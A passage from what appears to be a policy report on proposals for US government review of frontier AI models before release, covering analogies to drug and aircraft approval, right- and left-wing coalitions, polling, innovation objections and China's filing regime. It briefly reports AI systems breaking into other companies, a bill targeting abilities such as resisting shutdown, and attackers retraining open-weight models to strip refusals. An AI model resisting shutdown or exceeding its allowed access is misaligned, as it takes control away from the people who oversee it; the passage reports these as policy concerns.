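The results so far are uneven. Companies that own their code have moved fast. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, have struggled. By late May their maintainers had patched 75 of the roughly 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked the company to slow down. In November, the security company VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public records, only 217 of them marked as fixed (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026).

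That comparison is too harsh. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the records cover only open-source software, so they leave out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly patched in their own products. Many of the findings may also never have reached a maintainer. By May, Anthropic had passed on fewer than a tenth of the open-source flaws that the model rated as serious. Even so, 217 recorded fixes in seven months is a small number. A delay does little for maintainers who have no time to use it, and paying for more maintainers might do more good than adding weeks to the delay.

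AI is also making patches less effective as protection. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. Open-source programmers work in public, so a fix can itself be a clue. Users who are slow to install updates may be more exposed than before.

The head-start argument hardly applies to biological weapons. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think defenders might have needed only a few weeks for Mythos, but vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems for detecting new pathogens take far longer. Holding back a model until those defences were ready could take years, which is close to a veto. They recommend building the defences now instead of relying on approval to provide the time.

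The argument also doesn't show that the government has to be involved, since Anthropic set up a head start on its own. A government could require less cautious developers to do the same, and could perhaps help choose who gets early access.

### Comparisons with drugs, aircraft and nuclear power

Supporters often compare AI with industries that already need approval. Kevin Hassett's remark about an FDA drug is the best-known example from 2026, but his full statement was narrower. As Goldman reported it, he was talking about future models that "could potentially create vulnerabilities", with Mythos as the first. He was describing a process for models with dangerous hacking skills, not trials for every chatbot.

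The drug comparison fits best on the burden of proof. A drug company has to produce evidence it might not otherwise have gathered before it can sell a drug, so the public does not have to wait for injuries to learn that the drug is dangerous. Drug approval was milder at first. Salvador notes that the 1938 law gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962 and added a requirement to show that drugs work. "An FDA for AI" could mean something like the 1938 system, in which a company could go ahead unless the regulator objected in time.

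The comparison with drug approval fails because a general model has no defined set of uses and no single outcome for a regulator to measure. A drug company proposes a particular dose for a particular disease in particular patients, and trials count outcomes such as deaths, recoveries and side effects. A general model can be put to many uses, and the skill that lets it repair a flaw in a program also lets it exploit one. Attackers also look for behaviour that the testers missed, whereas patients in a trial are not trying to get a different effect from the drug. The comparison holds up better for a single danger, because testers can at least measure whether a model breaks into a particular test network. It is weakest on whether a model is safe to release, which is the question Sexton wants every evaluation to answer.

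Salvador prefers to base AI review on aircraft certification. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the manufacturer agree on the requirements for a new design and the tests that would show it meets them, and the FAA approves the design once it passes. For AI, the regulator and the developer would agree on requirements and experiments during training, the developer would run the experiments afterwards, and the regulator would then set the conditions for release. Like a new airliner, a frontier model is expensive, comes from one of a few companies and can be tested before it is sold.

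The trouble is writing the list. Engineers know a great deal about why aircraft crash, and they can load a wing until it breaks. Nobody has a comparable account of how a general model might cause a disaster, and new abilities can appear without warning. Salvador says as much, describing the difficulty of demonstrating safety as perhaps the most troubling problem for the whole scheme. (What tests before release can detect is a question for a later section.)

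The FAA grounded Boeing's 737-9 MAX in early 2024. Salvador also argues that any regulator with this kind of recall power effectively controls initial approval, because no company will launch a product it expects to lose. On this reasoning, the Commerce Department became something close to an approval regulator when it forced Fable 5 off the market.

Nuclear power is the closest match to AI in the kind of harm it could cause. An accident or a theft could hurt large numbers of people who had no part in the decision, and much of the relevant knowledge is secret. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires one permit to build a reactor and another to run it, so it has control before the danger exists. Reactors also need built-in features to prevent accidents. As equivalents for AI, Mark and Scher suggest keeping systems off outside networks and preventing anyone from copying the weights out.

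Belfield argues that although a trained model may be intangible, training one takes huge, visible data centres full of specialised chips. This answers critics who say that inspectors can count uranium but not software. Many steps in the supply chain for those chips involve only one to three companies, whereas the nuclear goods under export control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. The argument is good as long as dangerous abilities require enormous computing power, but Salvador gives a reason to doubt that they always will. By late 2023, a model with 7 billion parameters was outperforming the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. Banning an AI model would also deprive far more people of something they want than banning a reactor would, because a reactor does one job for a few operators, while people use the same AI model for homework, programming and medical questions.

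### Testing as a way to build trust

Some supporters argue that review would help the industry. Frazier and Rozenshtein expect companies and the armed forces to adopt the most powerful models slowly until they are confident that the models are reliable and controllable. They also note that public opposition has already slowed or stopped some of the construction projects that AI companies need. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said on December 8, 2026, that self-regulation "seldom sustains public trust" as a technology becomes more dangerous, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026).

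The argument is plausible, but none of these writers shows that customers adopted an AI model sooner because a government had tested it. It also holds only if the public can see that officials judged the model on the evidence. Sexton complains that the administration lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 without explaining why the model was now safe. A secret framework can hardly reassure people either, since they don't know what it requires.

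### What different supporters want

People who accept some version of the security case propose very different policies. At the lightest end, the Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) opposes approval but asks Congress to give CAISI more money to test frontier models. Leicht and Phillips-Robins would also begin with voluntary reviews at CAISI, and they expect legislation to follow eventually. They want CAISI to develop open-weight model tests that assume attackers will remove the safeguards. They reject Hassett's drug model as likely to stifle innovation.

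In May, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring developers to pass federal security reviews to stay eligible for government contracts, according to Index.vn's *Americans for Responsible Innovation urges US to vet AI models*. The reviews would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or weapons development. A developer that didn't want government business could presumably skip the reviews.

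Sexton wants mandatory vetting, first access for trusted defenders, and a ban on releasing any model that fails. CAISI or licensed private auditors could do the vetting, and CAISI would get at least $100 million a year. Sexton denies wanting to give the government a standing veto, saying it already has one in practice. But a rule that keeps failed models off the market is a form of approval, even if, as Sexton proposes, each block has a time limit and officials can reverse it. Smith wants Congress to give an agency authority to impose safety standards, much as the FDA does for drugs, and to hire experts to carry out mandatory tests.

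Belfield, Salvador, and Mark and Scher propose the most extensive schemes, in which approval could begin before training. Licensing also had prominent supporters before Mythos. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that the company supported licensing requirements with risk assessments before deployment. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, also called for licensing, with guarantees of security before release. Three years later OpenAI objected to making a government-approved preview the long-term default. The two positions are compatible, since a company can want a licensing law with published standards and still object to waiting for officials who have no published standards.

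## Supporters on the right and the left

By the spring of 2026, people with no background in security were also demanding that AI models get government approval before release. Some were populist conservatives who had helped elect Donald Trump, and others were left-wing members of Congress who opposed most of what he did. They described technology companies in very similar terms but wanted different things from review. American unions, which share many of the left's worries about AI, barely mentioned review.

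### The Humans First letter

In mid-May 2026, more than 60 of Trump's supporters sent him a letter asking for compulsory government approval of the most powerful AI models. Humans First, a self-described conservative social movement, organised the letter. The signers included Steve Bannon, a former White House strategist who hosts the *War Room* podcast, and Amy Kremer, the Tea Party activist who chairs Humans First. About three dozen of the signers were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also lists Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for AI regulation for years.

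The signers wanted an executive order creating a licensing system, in which frontier models would need testing and then government approval before release. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* quotes Bannon as saying "we must have mandatory testing and government approval." Axios also reported that even the administration officials who supported testing had backed away from requiring approval.

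According to the letter, frontier models threaten American security, children, workers and the country's "way of life". But most of the dangers it describes concern security: attacks on infrastructure and banks, interference in elections, biological weapons and harm to the armed forces. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) quotes the letter's comparison of these models to nuclear materials and aircraft, which the government already controls or certifies. An agency that followed the letter would build a security review much like the ones in the previous section. It would have no guidance on how to test a model for harm to children, or on how many lost jobs would justify refusing a release.

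Daniel Schiff, a policy scientist at Purdue University, told WCBM that the letter might not change policy by itself. He thought the coalition behind it mattered more, because it has money, works in the states, and can fund candidates and talk to church groups.

### Family, faith and nation

In *How President Trump Can Ensure AI Serves Families and Communities*, Cochrane (2026), a senior fellow at the Institute for Family Studies, argues that CAISI already vets some models for security but that its mandate does not give priority to families. Cochrane wants a presidential commission on AI and the family to advise CAISI on what to test. Testers would check whether a model flatters or manipulates people, especially children, the elderly and people with mental disabilities, and whether its safeguards work.

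Cochrane's proposal is also milder than the letter that Toscano, a colleague at the institute, had just signed. It would not require developers to wait for permission. Companies would have to take part in ongoing testing to win government contracts, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would revise its guidance on unfair and deceptive practices. Private verification organisations would assess models before and after release.

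Religious conservatives have a broader concern about what machines should be allowed to do to human life and work. In 2025 two evangelical leaders with ties to Trump, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to him about it. The Christian Post's *Evangelicals dub Trump AI president, call for advisory council* quotes their request for attention "not only to what AI CAN do but also what it SHOULD do." A few weeks earlier, Fox News reported, Pope Leo XIV had likened the rise of AI to the Industrial Revolution and urged Catholics to respond to its effects on human dignity and work. Someone concerned with human dignity can object to a product, such as a chatbot that replaces a friend, even if it passes every security test.

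People who share this concern do not necessarily support licensing. Moore and Rodriguez asked only for an advisory council or something similar, and Moore called himself "both an AI accelerationist and also an AI alarmist." The church leaders who signed the Humans First letter a year later asked for much more.

The nationalist argument is that a powerful model is a strategic asset, so its owners should not be free to do as they like with it. The signers complained that some companies had openly discussed selling their most capable systems to countries with different values. Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release* quotes their view that no private corporation should have "unilateral authority" to release technology that could affect national security. They also called the companies' leaders "unelected elites", a phrase populists more often use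 for civil servants and judges. The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret* quotes Kremer's complaint about weak regulation: "There are more regulations on a ham sandwich".

### Corporate power and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, made almost the same comparison in September 2026, when he said that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck." He was announcing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont. Sanders said that the American people and people around the world should decide the future of humanity, not a "handful of Big Tech oligarchs." *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office, quotes both men.

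Sanders also argued that the companies had broken their promises. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published some form of commitment to stop or delay work if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards. Sanders's office said none of them had taken "meaningful steps" to honour it, even after their own AI systems had broken into other companies. The complaint is fair about development, which none of them had paused, but less fair about release, since Anthropic had kept Mythos-class models from the public for nine weeks that spring.

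A bill from Sanders and Casar would go much further than pre-release review. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would permanently ban anyone from building or releasing superintelligent AI. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown. People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The bill has not become law.

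The Humans First proposal would let a developer build a model before asking permission to release it. Sanders and Casar would stop developers from building models until reviewers were ready, and they would ban superintelligence regardless of any review.

The Act's effect therefore depends on how it defines superintelligence, and the definition in the summary is broad. It includes any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to do so. A strict regulator might decide that this already covers models on sale, depending on whose performance it used as the standard and how many tasks it counted as a broad range. If so, the Act would serve mainly to withdraw some current models from sale rather than to limit future ones.

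Sanders had taken a similar approach in March. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. A forum post, *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, quotes the bill as requiring that law to stop companies "from releasing harmful products into the world". The harms it lists include damage to working families, privacy, civil rights and the future of humanity, a far wider range than any testing agency now measures.

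Other Democrats have asked for something closer to ordinary regulation. In Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland called for "mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime," though he too wanted to "pump the brakes" until the rules were ready.

### What the unions have asked for

American unions want strong rules on AI, but no major union appears to have called for the government to test or approve frontier models before release. Their demands are mostly about employers.

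The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, published its AI principles in October 2025. According to Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025), it wants openness from companies about the data they collect, human review of automated decisions, and a ban on AI surveillance that helps employers penalise workers or fight unions. It also wants retraining for workers, and intellectual property rights for creative workers whose work and likenesses companies use to train models. Its reasoning is similar to Sanders's. The School Leader's *AFL-CIO Launches "Workers First Initiative on AI"* quotes its view that AI is too important to leave to "Big Tech CEOs and billionaires."

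One of its principles does apply before release. AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for worker input into research and development as well as deployment and collective bargaining. Tech Policy Press' *How major labor unions are positioning on AI* reports that Kung Feng, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who studied unions' public statements, found broad agreement that affected workers should help design the technology. This would give workers a voice inside the company but would not give officials the power to stop a release.

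The unions' priorities make sense because a tester can measure whether a model writes good legal summaries, but not whether a law firm will use it to dismiss half its paralegals. Unions have had more success through contracts. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* describes how the Culinary Workers Union in Las Vegas won advance notice of new technology in casinos. Writers and journalists also won contract terms on AI. Union leaders have lobbied state governments too, so they have a strong reason to oppose any federal law that introduces testing in exchange for preempting state rules.

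In the spring of 2026, the AFL-CIO's technology institute and about 40 other organisations wrote to Congress, warning that employers' use of AI could endanger workers' rights and expose workers to discrimination (Economic Policy Institute, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute added its name to the letter after it was sent.

The Future of Life Institute appears on both sides of the alliance. One of its staff signed the Humans First letter, and its representatives had shared the 2025 evangelical letter with journalists, according to Time's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, welcomed Trump's June order but said that "voluntary frameworks are not enough" in the institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026). The agreement between left and right is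 therefore partly the work of an organisation that sought allies on both sides, which makes it weaker evidence of a spontaneous consensus than it first appears. This doesn't mean that the pastors or the unions are insincere.

### Where the two camps part

The two camps would give the power of review to different people. The Humans First signers asked a president they support to act by executive order, while Sanders and Casar want Congress to create a new department with its own scientific advisers. Many progressives distrust the present administration on AI. In 2025, according to the AI Now Institute, more than 90 labour, consumer and other groups issued a rival to the White House's AI plan, saying the White House's plan was "written by Big Tech interests".

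Voters' answers show some of the same partisanship. In May 2026 the Institute for Family Studies asked about the White House's proposal to vet AI systems, and 90% of Trump voters supported it, compared with 79% of Harris voters. When it asked about testing for national security and family well-being without mentioning the White House, the gap disappeared. The institute's *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* had predicted that it would. If Democrats win the presidency, the gap could easily reappear with Democratic voters more supportive.

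They would also disagree about bias. Conservatives mostly mean political slant in a model's answers, and Cochrane notes that an executive order already bars federal agencies from buying ideologically biased AI. Progressives and unions mostly mean discrimination, as when a hiring tool rejects black applicants more often. A separate order challenged state laws against such discrimination, and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Leading civil rights organizations respond to executive order* accused the administration of punishing states for protecting their residents. A model adjusted to pass one side's test might fail the other's. A review limited to hacking and weapons is easier to agree on partly because it avoids this dispute.

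Supporters on the right and the left both worry about AI's effect on jobs, but they propose different remedies. Bannon has warned his audience for more than a year that AI could devastate jobs. Cochrane's article proposes that federal agencies, including the Labor Department, develop audits and standards for this risk, but it gives unions no role and does not propose redistributing the profits from AI. The AFL-CIO mainly wants stronger bargaining power.

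The disagreement over whether to have safer AI or less of it doesn't follow party lines. The Humans First signers wrote that America should lead the world in AI innovation, and the AFL-CIO describes a future in which new technology makes work better and safer. Sanders wants to stop some kinds of AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) points out that he and Bannon have both campaigned against data centres. The disagreement matters for the design of review because people who want safer AI need a test that good models can pass in reasonable time, while those who want less AI have no reason to object to a long queue.

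Supporters on the right and the left work together best when the question is only whether developers should face a compulsory check. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have sponsored an AI bill together. Supporters would find it much harder to agree on who should run the check and what would count as failure.

### Who rejects review on each side

The strongest opponents of review on the right were the people closest to Trump. Three days after news of the Humans First letter broke, he cancelled the signing of an order that would have set up a government testing regime. According to *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), David Sacks, his former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, played key roles in lobbying against the order. Axios reported that the prevailing view in the White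 House was that America would win the race with China by keeping regulation light.

Some conservatives fall between them and Bannon, accepting testing as long as companies can refuse it. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, praised the June order for allowing tests in a "voluntary and timely manner". Mahmood (2026), in *AFPI Responds to New AI EO*, also said that America must achieve "complete AI dominance." The institute and the Humans First signers both appeal to American strength, but they disagree about whether a compulsory check increases or limits it.

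Opponents are harder to find on the left, where no prominent group appears to have campaigned against testing models before release. Progressives do criticise how this administration does it, and the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, has called the result a de facto licensing system. For unions, review is more a matter of priorities, since a campaign for federal testing would compete with campaigns for contracts and state laws.

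### What the polls asked

The most neutral pollsters have asked mainly how worried people are about AI and how fast it should develop. Most poll questions about government review have come from groups that want more regulation.

In a September 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center, which is run by the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). A Quinnipiac University poll that month found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It surveyed 1,202 people, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*.

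Three advocacy or policy groups commissioned polls on review. The Institute for Family Studies used the polling company YouGov. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants security reviews for government contractors, gave its results to The Hill, which published them in *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026). The AI Policy Institute published its results in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The survey company Verasight paid for its own poll and reported the results in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026).

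| Poll and sponsor | Date (2026) and sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC (Labow) | September 24–28; 2,140 adults | Whether AI in the US is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released September 30; 1,202 adults | Requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
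| Institute for Family Studies | May 7; 1,000 Americans | The White House's proposal to vet AI systems for safety | 82% support, 4% oppose |
| Institute for Family Studies | Same poll | Evaluating AI for its effect on children and families | 87% support |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation (The Hill) | Published May 14; Republican voters | Mandatory testing, voluntary testing or none | 71% mandatory, 17% voluntary, 12% none |
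| AI Policy Institute | June 10–11; 1,007 likely voters | Required or voluntary government review of the most capable models | 65% required, 22% voluntary |
| Verasight | June 18–19; 1,690 adults | Federal authority to block the release of a system found to pose a risk | 80% support |
| Verasight | Same poll | Who should generally have the final say when government and companies disagree over safety | 49% government, 16% companies, 35% not sure |

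General worry about AI is a poor guide to support for review. In the AI Policy Institute's sample, 61% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52% of Republicans, yet 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans supported a formal review process before release. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. People who think AI is moving too fast may want other measures, such as a licence, a tax, fewer data centres or a union contract.

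The best evidence of public support for compulsory review is an AI Policy Institute poll in which respondents favored it by 65% to 22%. On most of the policy questions, respondents had to choose between two approaches and were given the strongest objection to each. The sample came from online panels that people choose to join, a weaker method than AP-NORC's random recruitment. Support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the wording, and was lowest for national security testing by the federal government, which is closest to what officials were already doing. When the alternative was a light-touch approach, 68% preferred a formal review "like new drugs".

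Approval is a different question from testing, as the two Verasight results show. Four in five adults would let the government block a system "found to pose a risk", but in that question the danger had already been established. Support for the government fell to 49% when the question was who should prevail in a dispute over safety. The two questions differ, and many people were unsure rather than opposed. Still, a licensing system matters most when the evidence is unclear and a model's safety is disputed.

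The week after the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 off the market, Verasight asked people whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge whether a model was safe. Most respondents (56%) said they didn't know enough about the situation, while 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic.

The polling on children also has limits. The 87% majority for testing AI's effect on families is good evidence that the public wants a broader review than the June order provides, but it doesn't show that people would accept a delay to get it. The Institute for Family Studies also described its main result in two ways. Its write-up presents the 82% as support for the White House's proposal to vet AI systems, but Cochrane called it support for "mandatory AI safety testing", a stronger claim. *Parents Demand Real AI Guardrails* (2026), from the advocacy group National Parents Union, reports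 that 8 in 10 parents in a March poll for the group wanted Congress to pass meaningful protections for children. The group used the result to attack a particular online safety bill, and such protections need not involve testing a model before release.

Support remained very high when Quinnipiac mentioned slower development as a drawback. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81% in the Quinnipiac poll put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of AI innovation. But companies can meet independent standards without asking a government for permission, and a general slowdown is easier to accept than losing a tool one already uses. When Quinnipiac offered four options on pace, 47% preferred to slow down, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

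People who want the government to act on AI often doubt that it can. A Pew Research Center study found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, with more doubt among Democrats than Republicans, according to University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact*. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). This distrust would be a problem for any approval system from the start, because the public would have to rely on the judgement of officials whom most people don't expect to do the job well.

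## The innovation case against review

Many opponents of review accept that some AI models are dangerous. David Sacks, the investor who helped persuade Trump not to sign an AI security order in May 2026, has described Anthropic's Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He opposes government approval because he expects it to do the country more harm than good. Technology investors and free-market research groups make much the same case, objecting mainly to the delay, the expense, and the advantage for competitors who would face neither.

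### What delay withholds

When a government holds back a useful model, the people who would have used it lose its benefits. For 13 days last summer, only about 20 companies could use GPT-5.6, and everyone else had to use older tools. Opponents add that delay can also slow later models, because a developer whose rival is waiting for clearance has less reason to hurry. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, attributed much of AI's progress to a "very rapid treadmill of constant leapfrogging" between labs.

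Investors also worry about money. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that the June interventions were "hugely bearish", because investors may value a lab less if officials control when it can sell its best product. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supports clear regulation but said "it's hard to build when there's a moving target." A law with published standards would largely address Pincus's complaint, but it might not address Kedrosky's, since officials could still control when a lab sells its product.

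Opponents also expect officials to delay releases too much. An official who clears a model that later helps hackers shut down a hospital will have to explain that decision to Congress. But an official who holds back a harmless model for three months will probably never hear from the people it would have helped, since most of them won't know what they missed. Economists have long made the same complaint about drug regulators.

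This complaint applies less well to leading AI models. OpenAI had a finished product and a large audience, and its chief executive complained on social media. Sacks, several investors and a civil liberties advocate criticised the GPT-5.6 restrictions within days, so officials did feel pressure to end them. The complaint is stronger for small developers that nobody is watching, and for models that a company never builds because it expects a long review.

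Queues could make the wait longer. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) supported a leaked draft of the June order that included a 90-day window before release, but they called the window "a real cost" and doubted that the government's testing centre had the resources to keep up. They cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, who pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, the centre would have about six models in review at once under a 90-day window, and about two under the 30-day limit in the final order.

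### Small developers and open weights

A developer under review needs lawyers, secure facilities and engineers who can answer testers' questions. Much of this costs the same whether the developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so review takes a larger share of a small company's budget. Sacks suspects that some large companies want rules because the rules will hurt their competitors more. In July he blamed the push for "bureaucratic controls" partly on "companies seeking regulatory capture". Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) notes that Anthropic had recently proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to global revenue.

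The August framework gave this argument some support. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House previewed the framework to a selected group of technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Companies that have read the rules can prepare for them, while their competitors have to guess. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the text. One of the two groups leading the effort, Americans for Responsible Innovation, itself wants security reviews for government contractors. It objected to the framework's secrecy and thought publishing the text would solve the problem.

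However, the largest companies have not acted as if review would protect them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta lobbied against the May order, although Meta could afford lawyers and testers far more easily than a start-up. Lawmakers can also spare small companies, as California did with its revenue threshold. Any company with enough money to train a frontier model could probably also afford a month of tests.

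Developers of open-weight models have a better complaint. When reviewers worry about a hosted model, its developer can tighten a filter, check who is using it, or start with selected customers. Anthropic and OpenAI did all three in 2026. An open-weight developer loses these options at release, and anyone who downloads the model can retrain it to drop its refusals. Testers should therefore assume that attackers will remove the safeguards, but then a model can pass only if it lacks the dangerous ability altogether. A strict test of hacking skill could effectively ban American developers from releasing capable open-weight models.

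Some supporters would accept that result, but the ban would not apply to Chinese developers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test of GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The model took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users, and turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases of the browser. If the US government blocked an American open-weight model with similar skill, American start-ups and researchers would lose access to it, but attackers could still use GLM. The block would protect people only if the American model was much more capable than any model already available to download.

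### Sacks's warning about China

Sacks made the competitive argument on June 8, six days after Trump signed the milder order. He told Fox Business that an "FDA for AI" could lose America the race because "we're only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts."

Sacks returned to this argument on July 17, the day after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in blind tests of front-end coding (building what users see on a website) at roughly 40% lower cost. Sacks complained that federal agencies were being pushed to approve models before release and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." He prefers "permissionless innovation", which he says is how America won the internet, with narrower measures for particular risks.

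The warning assumes that Chinese developers can release models without waiting for anyone. This is largely true as far as American review is concerned. The June order is voluntary, so no Chinese company has to take part, and American testers who examine a Chinese model after its release can only warn people. Congress could ban American cloud companies from hosting unreviewed models. This would keep some businesses from using them, but a hacker could still run a downloaded copy.

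It is not true of the Chinese system. China has required approval of public chatbots for longer than the United States has had a testing centre.

### How China reviews models

China's rules on generative AI took effect on August 15, 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, oversees them. The rules require a security assessment and an official filing for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". That phrase covers all the usual chatbots and image generators, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous study by Bit Wise that draws on official documents and 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers.

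Companies usually start by registering their algorithm, which is mostly a formality. Public generative services then need a second and much harder filing. A guide for companies in the southern city of Guangzhou, 广州市工业和信息化局's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out the steps:

1. The company notifies the provincial internet regulator and gets the filing form.
2. It gathers the required documents, which include a user agreement, a privacy policy, rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
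3. It carries out its own security assessment and creates test accounts for officials.
4. It submits the documents and accounts to the provincial regulator.
5. Provincial officials check the documents and test the model. If they are not satisfied, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and submits again.
6. The national regulator repeats both checks. It then issues a filing number or makes the company file again.

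Officials receive some test accounts with the company's extra moderation turned on and some with it turned off, so they can see what the model does by itself. American testers can do much the same when developers lend them versions with reduced safeguards. An app that only calls a model someone else has filed needs a lighter registration, with no security assessment report.

Scholars have disagreed about whether the filing amounts to a licence. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who wrote that many companies merely have to register, and Matt Sheehan, who found that regulators withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. The interviews mostly support Sheehan. A company cannot formally fail, but it can spend a long time adjusting its model and trying again. The filing is therefore approval in the terms set out earlier, and official announcements describe it that way. Beijing Municipal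 Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) describes a Mercedes-Benz assistant as having "passed the review of multiple national authorities" and as "approved for operation".

The number of services cleared through the system rose from 64 at the end of 2023 to 302 a year later, as Cui (2025) reported in China Daily. It reached 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The regulator's latest notice, 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), puts the total at 1,245 by October 31, 2026, with another 955 apps on the lighter register. The regulator publishes successes but not failures, so outsiders cannot calculate a pass rate.

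The clearest figure for waiting times comes from Beijing, where officials announced in February 2026 that one-to-one guidance had cut the average filing time from four months to two (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). Companies elsewhere may wait longer, and even two months is twice the longest period of government access in the American order.

### What Chinese progress under review shows

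Chinese labs produced Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 even though public chatbots in China wait months for clearance. That makes it hard to argue that compulsory review inevitably ruins a national AI industry. But China's tests are quite different from the ones Americans are debating, so Chinese progress doesn't show that a security review would impose little burden.

The lawyers and other insiders Bit Wise interviewed all agreed that the main concern is content. Chatbots in China have to reflect "core socialist values", and a company can largely achieve this with blocked keywords, filters and some retraining. These changes need not make the model worse at programming. A model that fails a test for hacking or weapons skills is harder to fix, because the dangerous ability may be inseparable from a useful one.

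Companies can also work around the wait. Bit Wise suggests that some may sell to businesses or launch abroad while their filing is pending. Chinese labs update their models all the time, but the regulator recorded a change to only one existing filing in September and October 2026. So most upgrades probably don't require a company to start the process over, though some companies may file a new version as a new service. Nobody knows how fast Chinese labs would have moved without the filing requirement.

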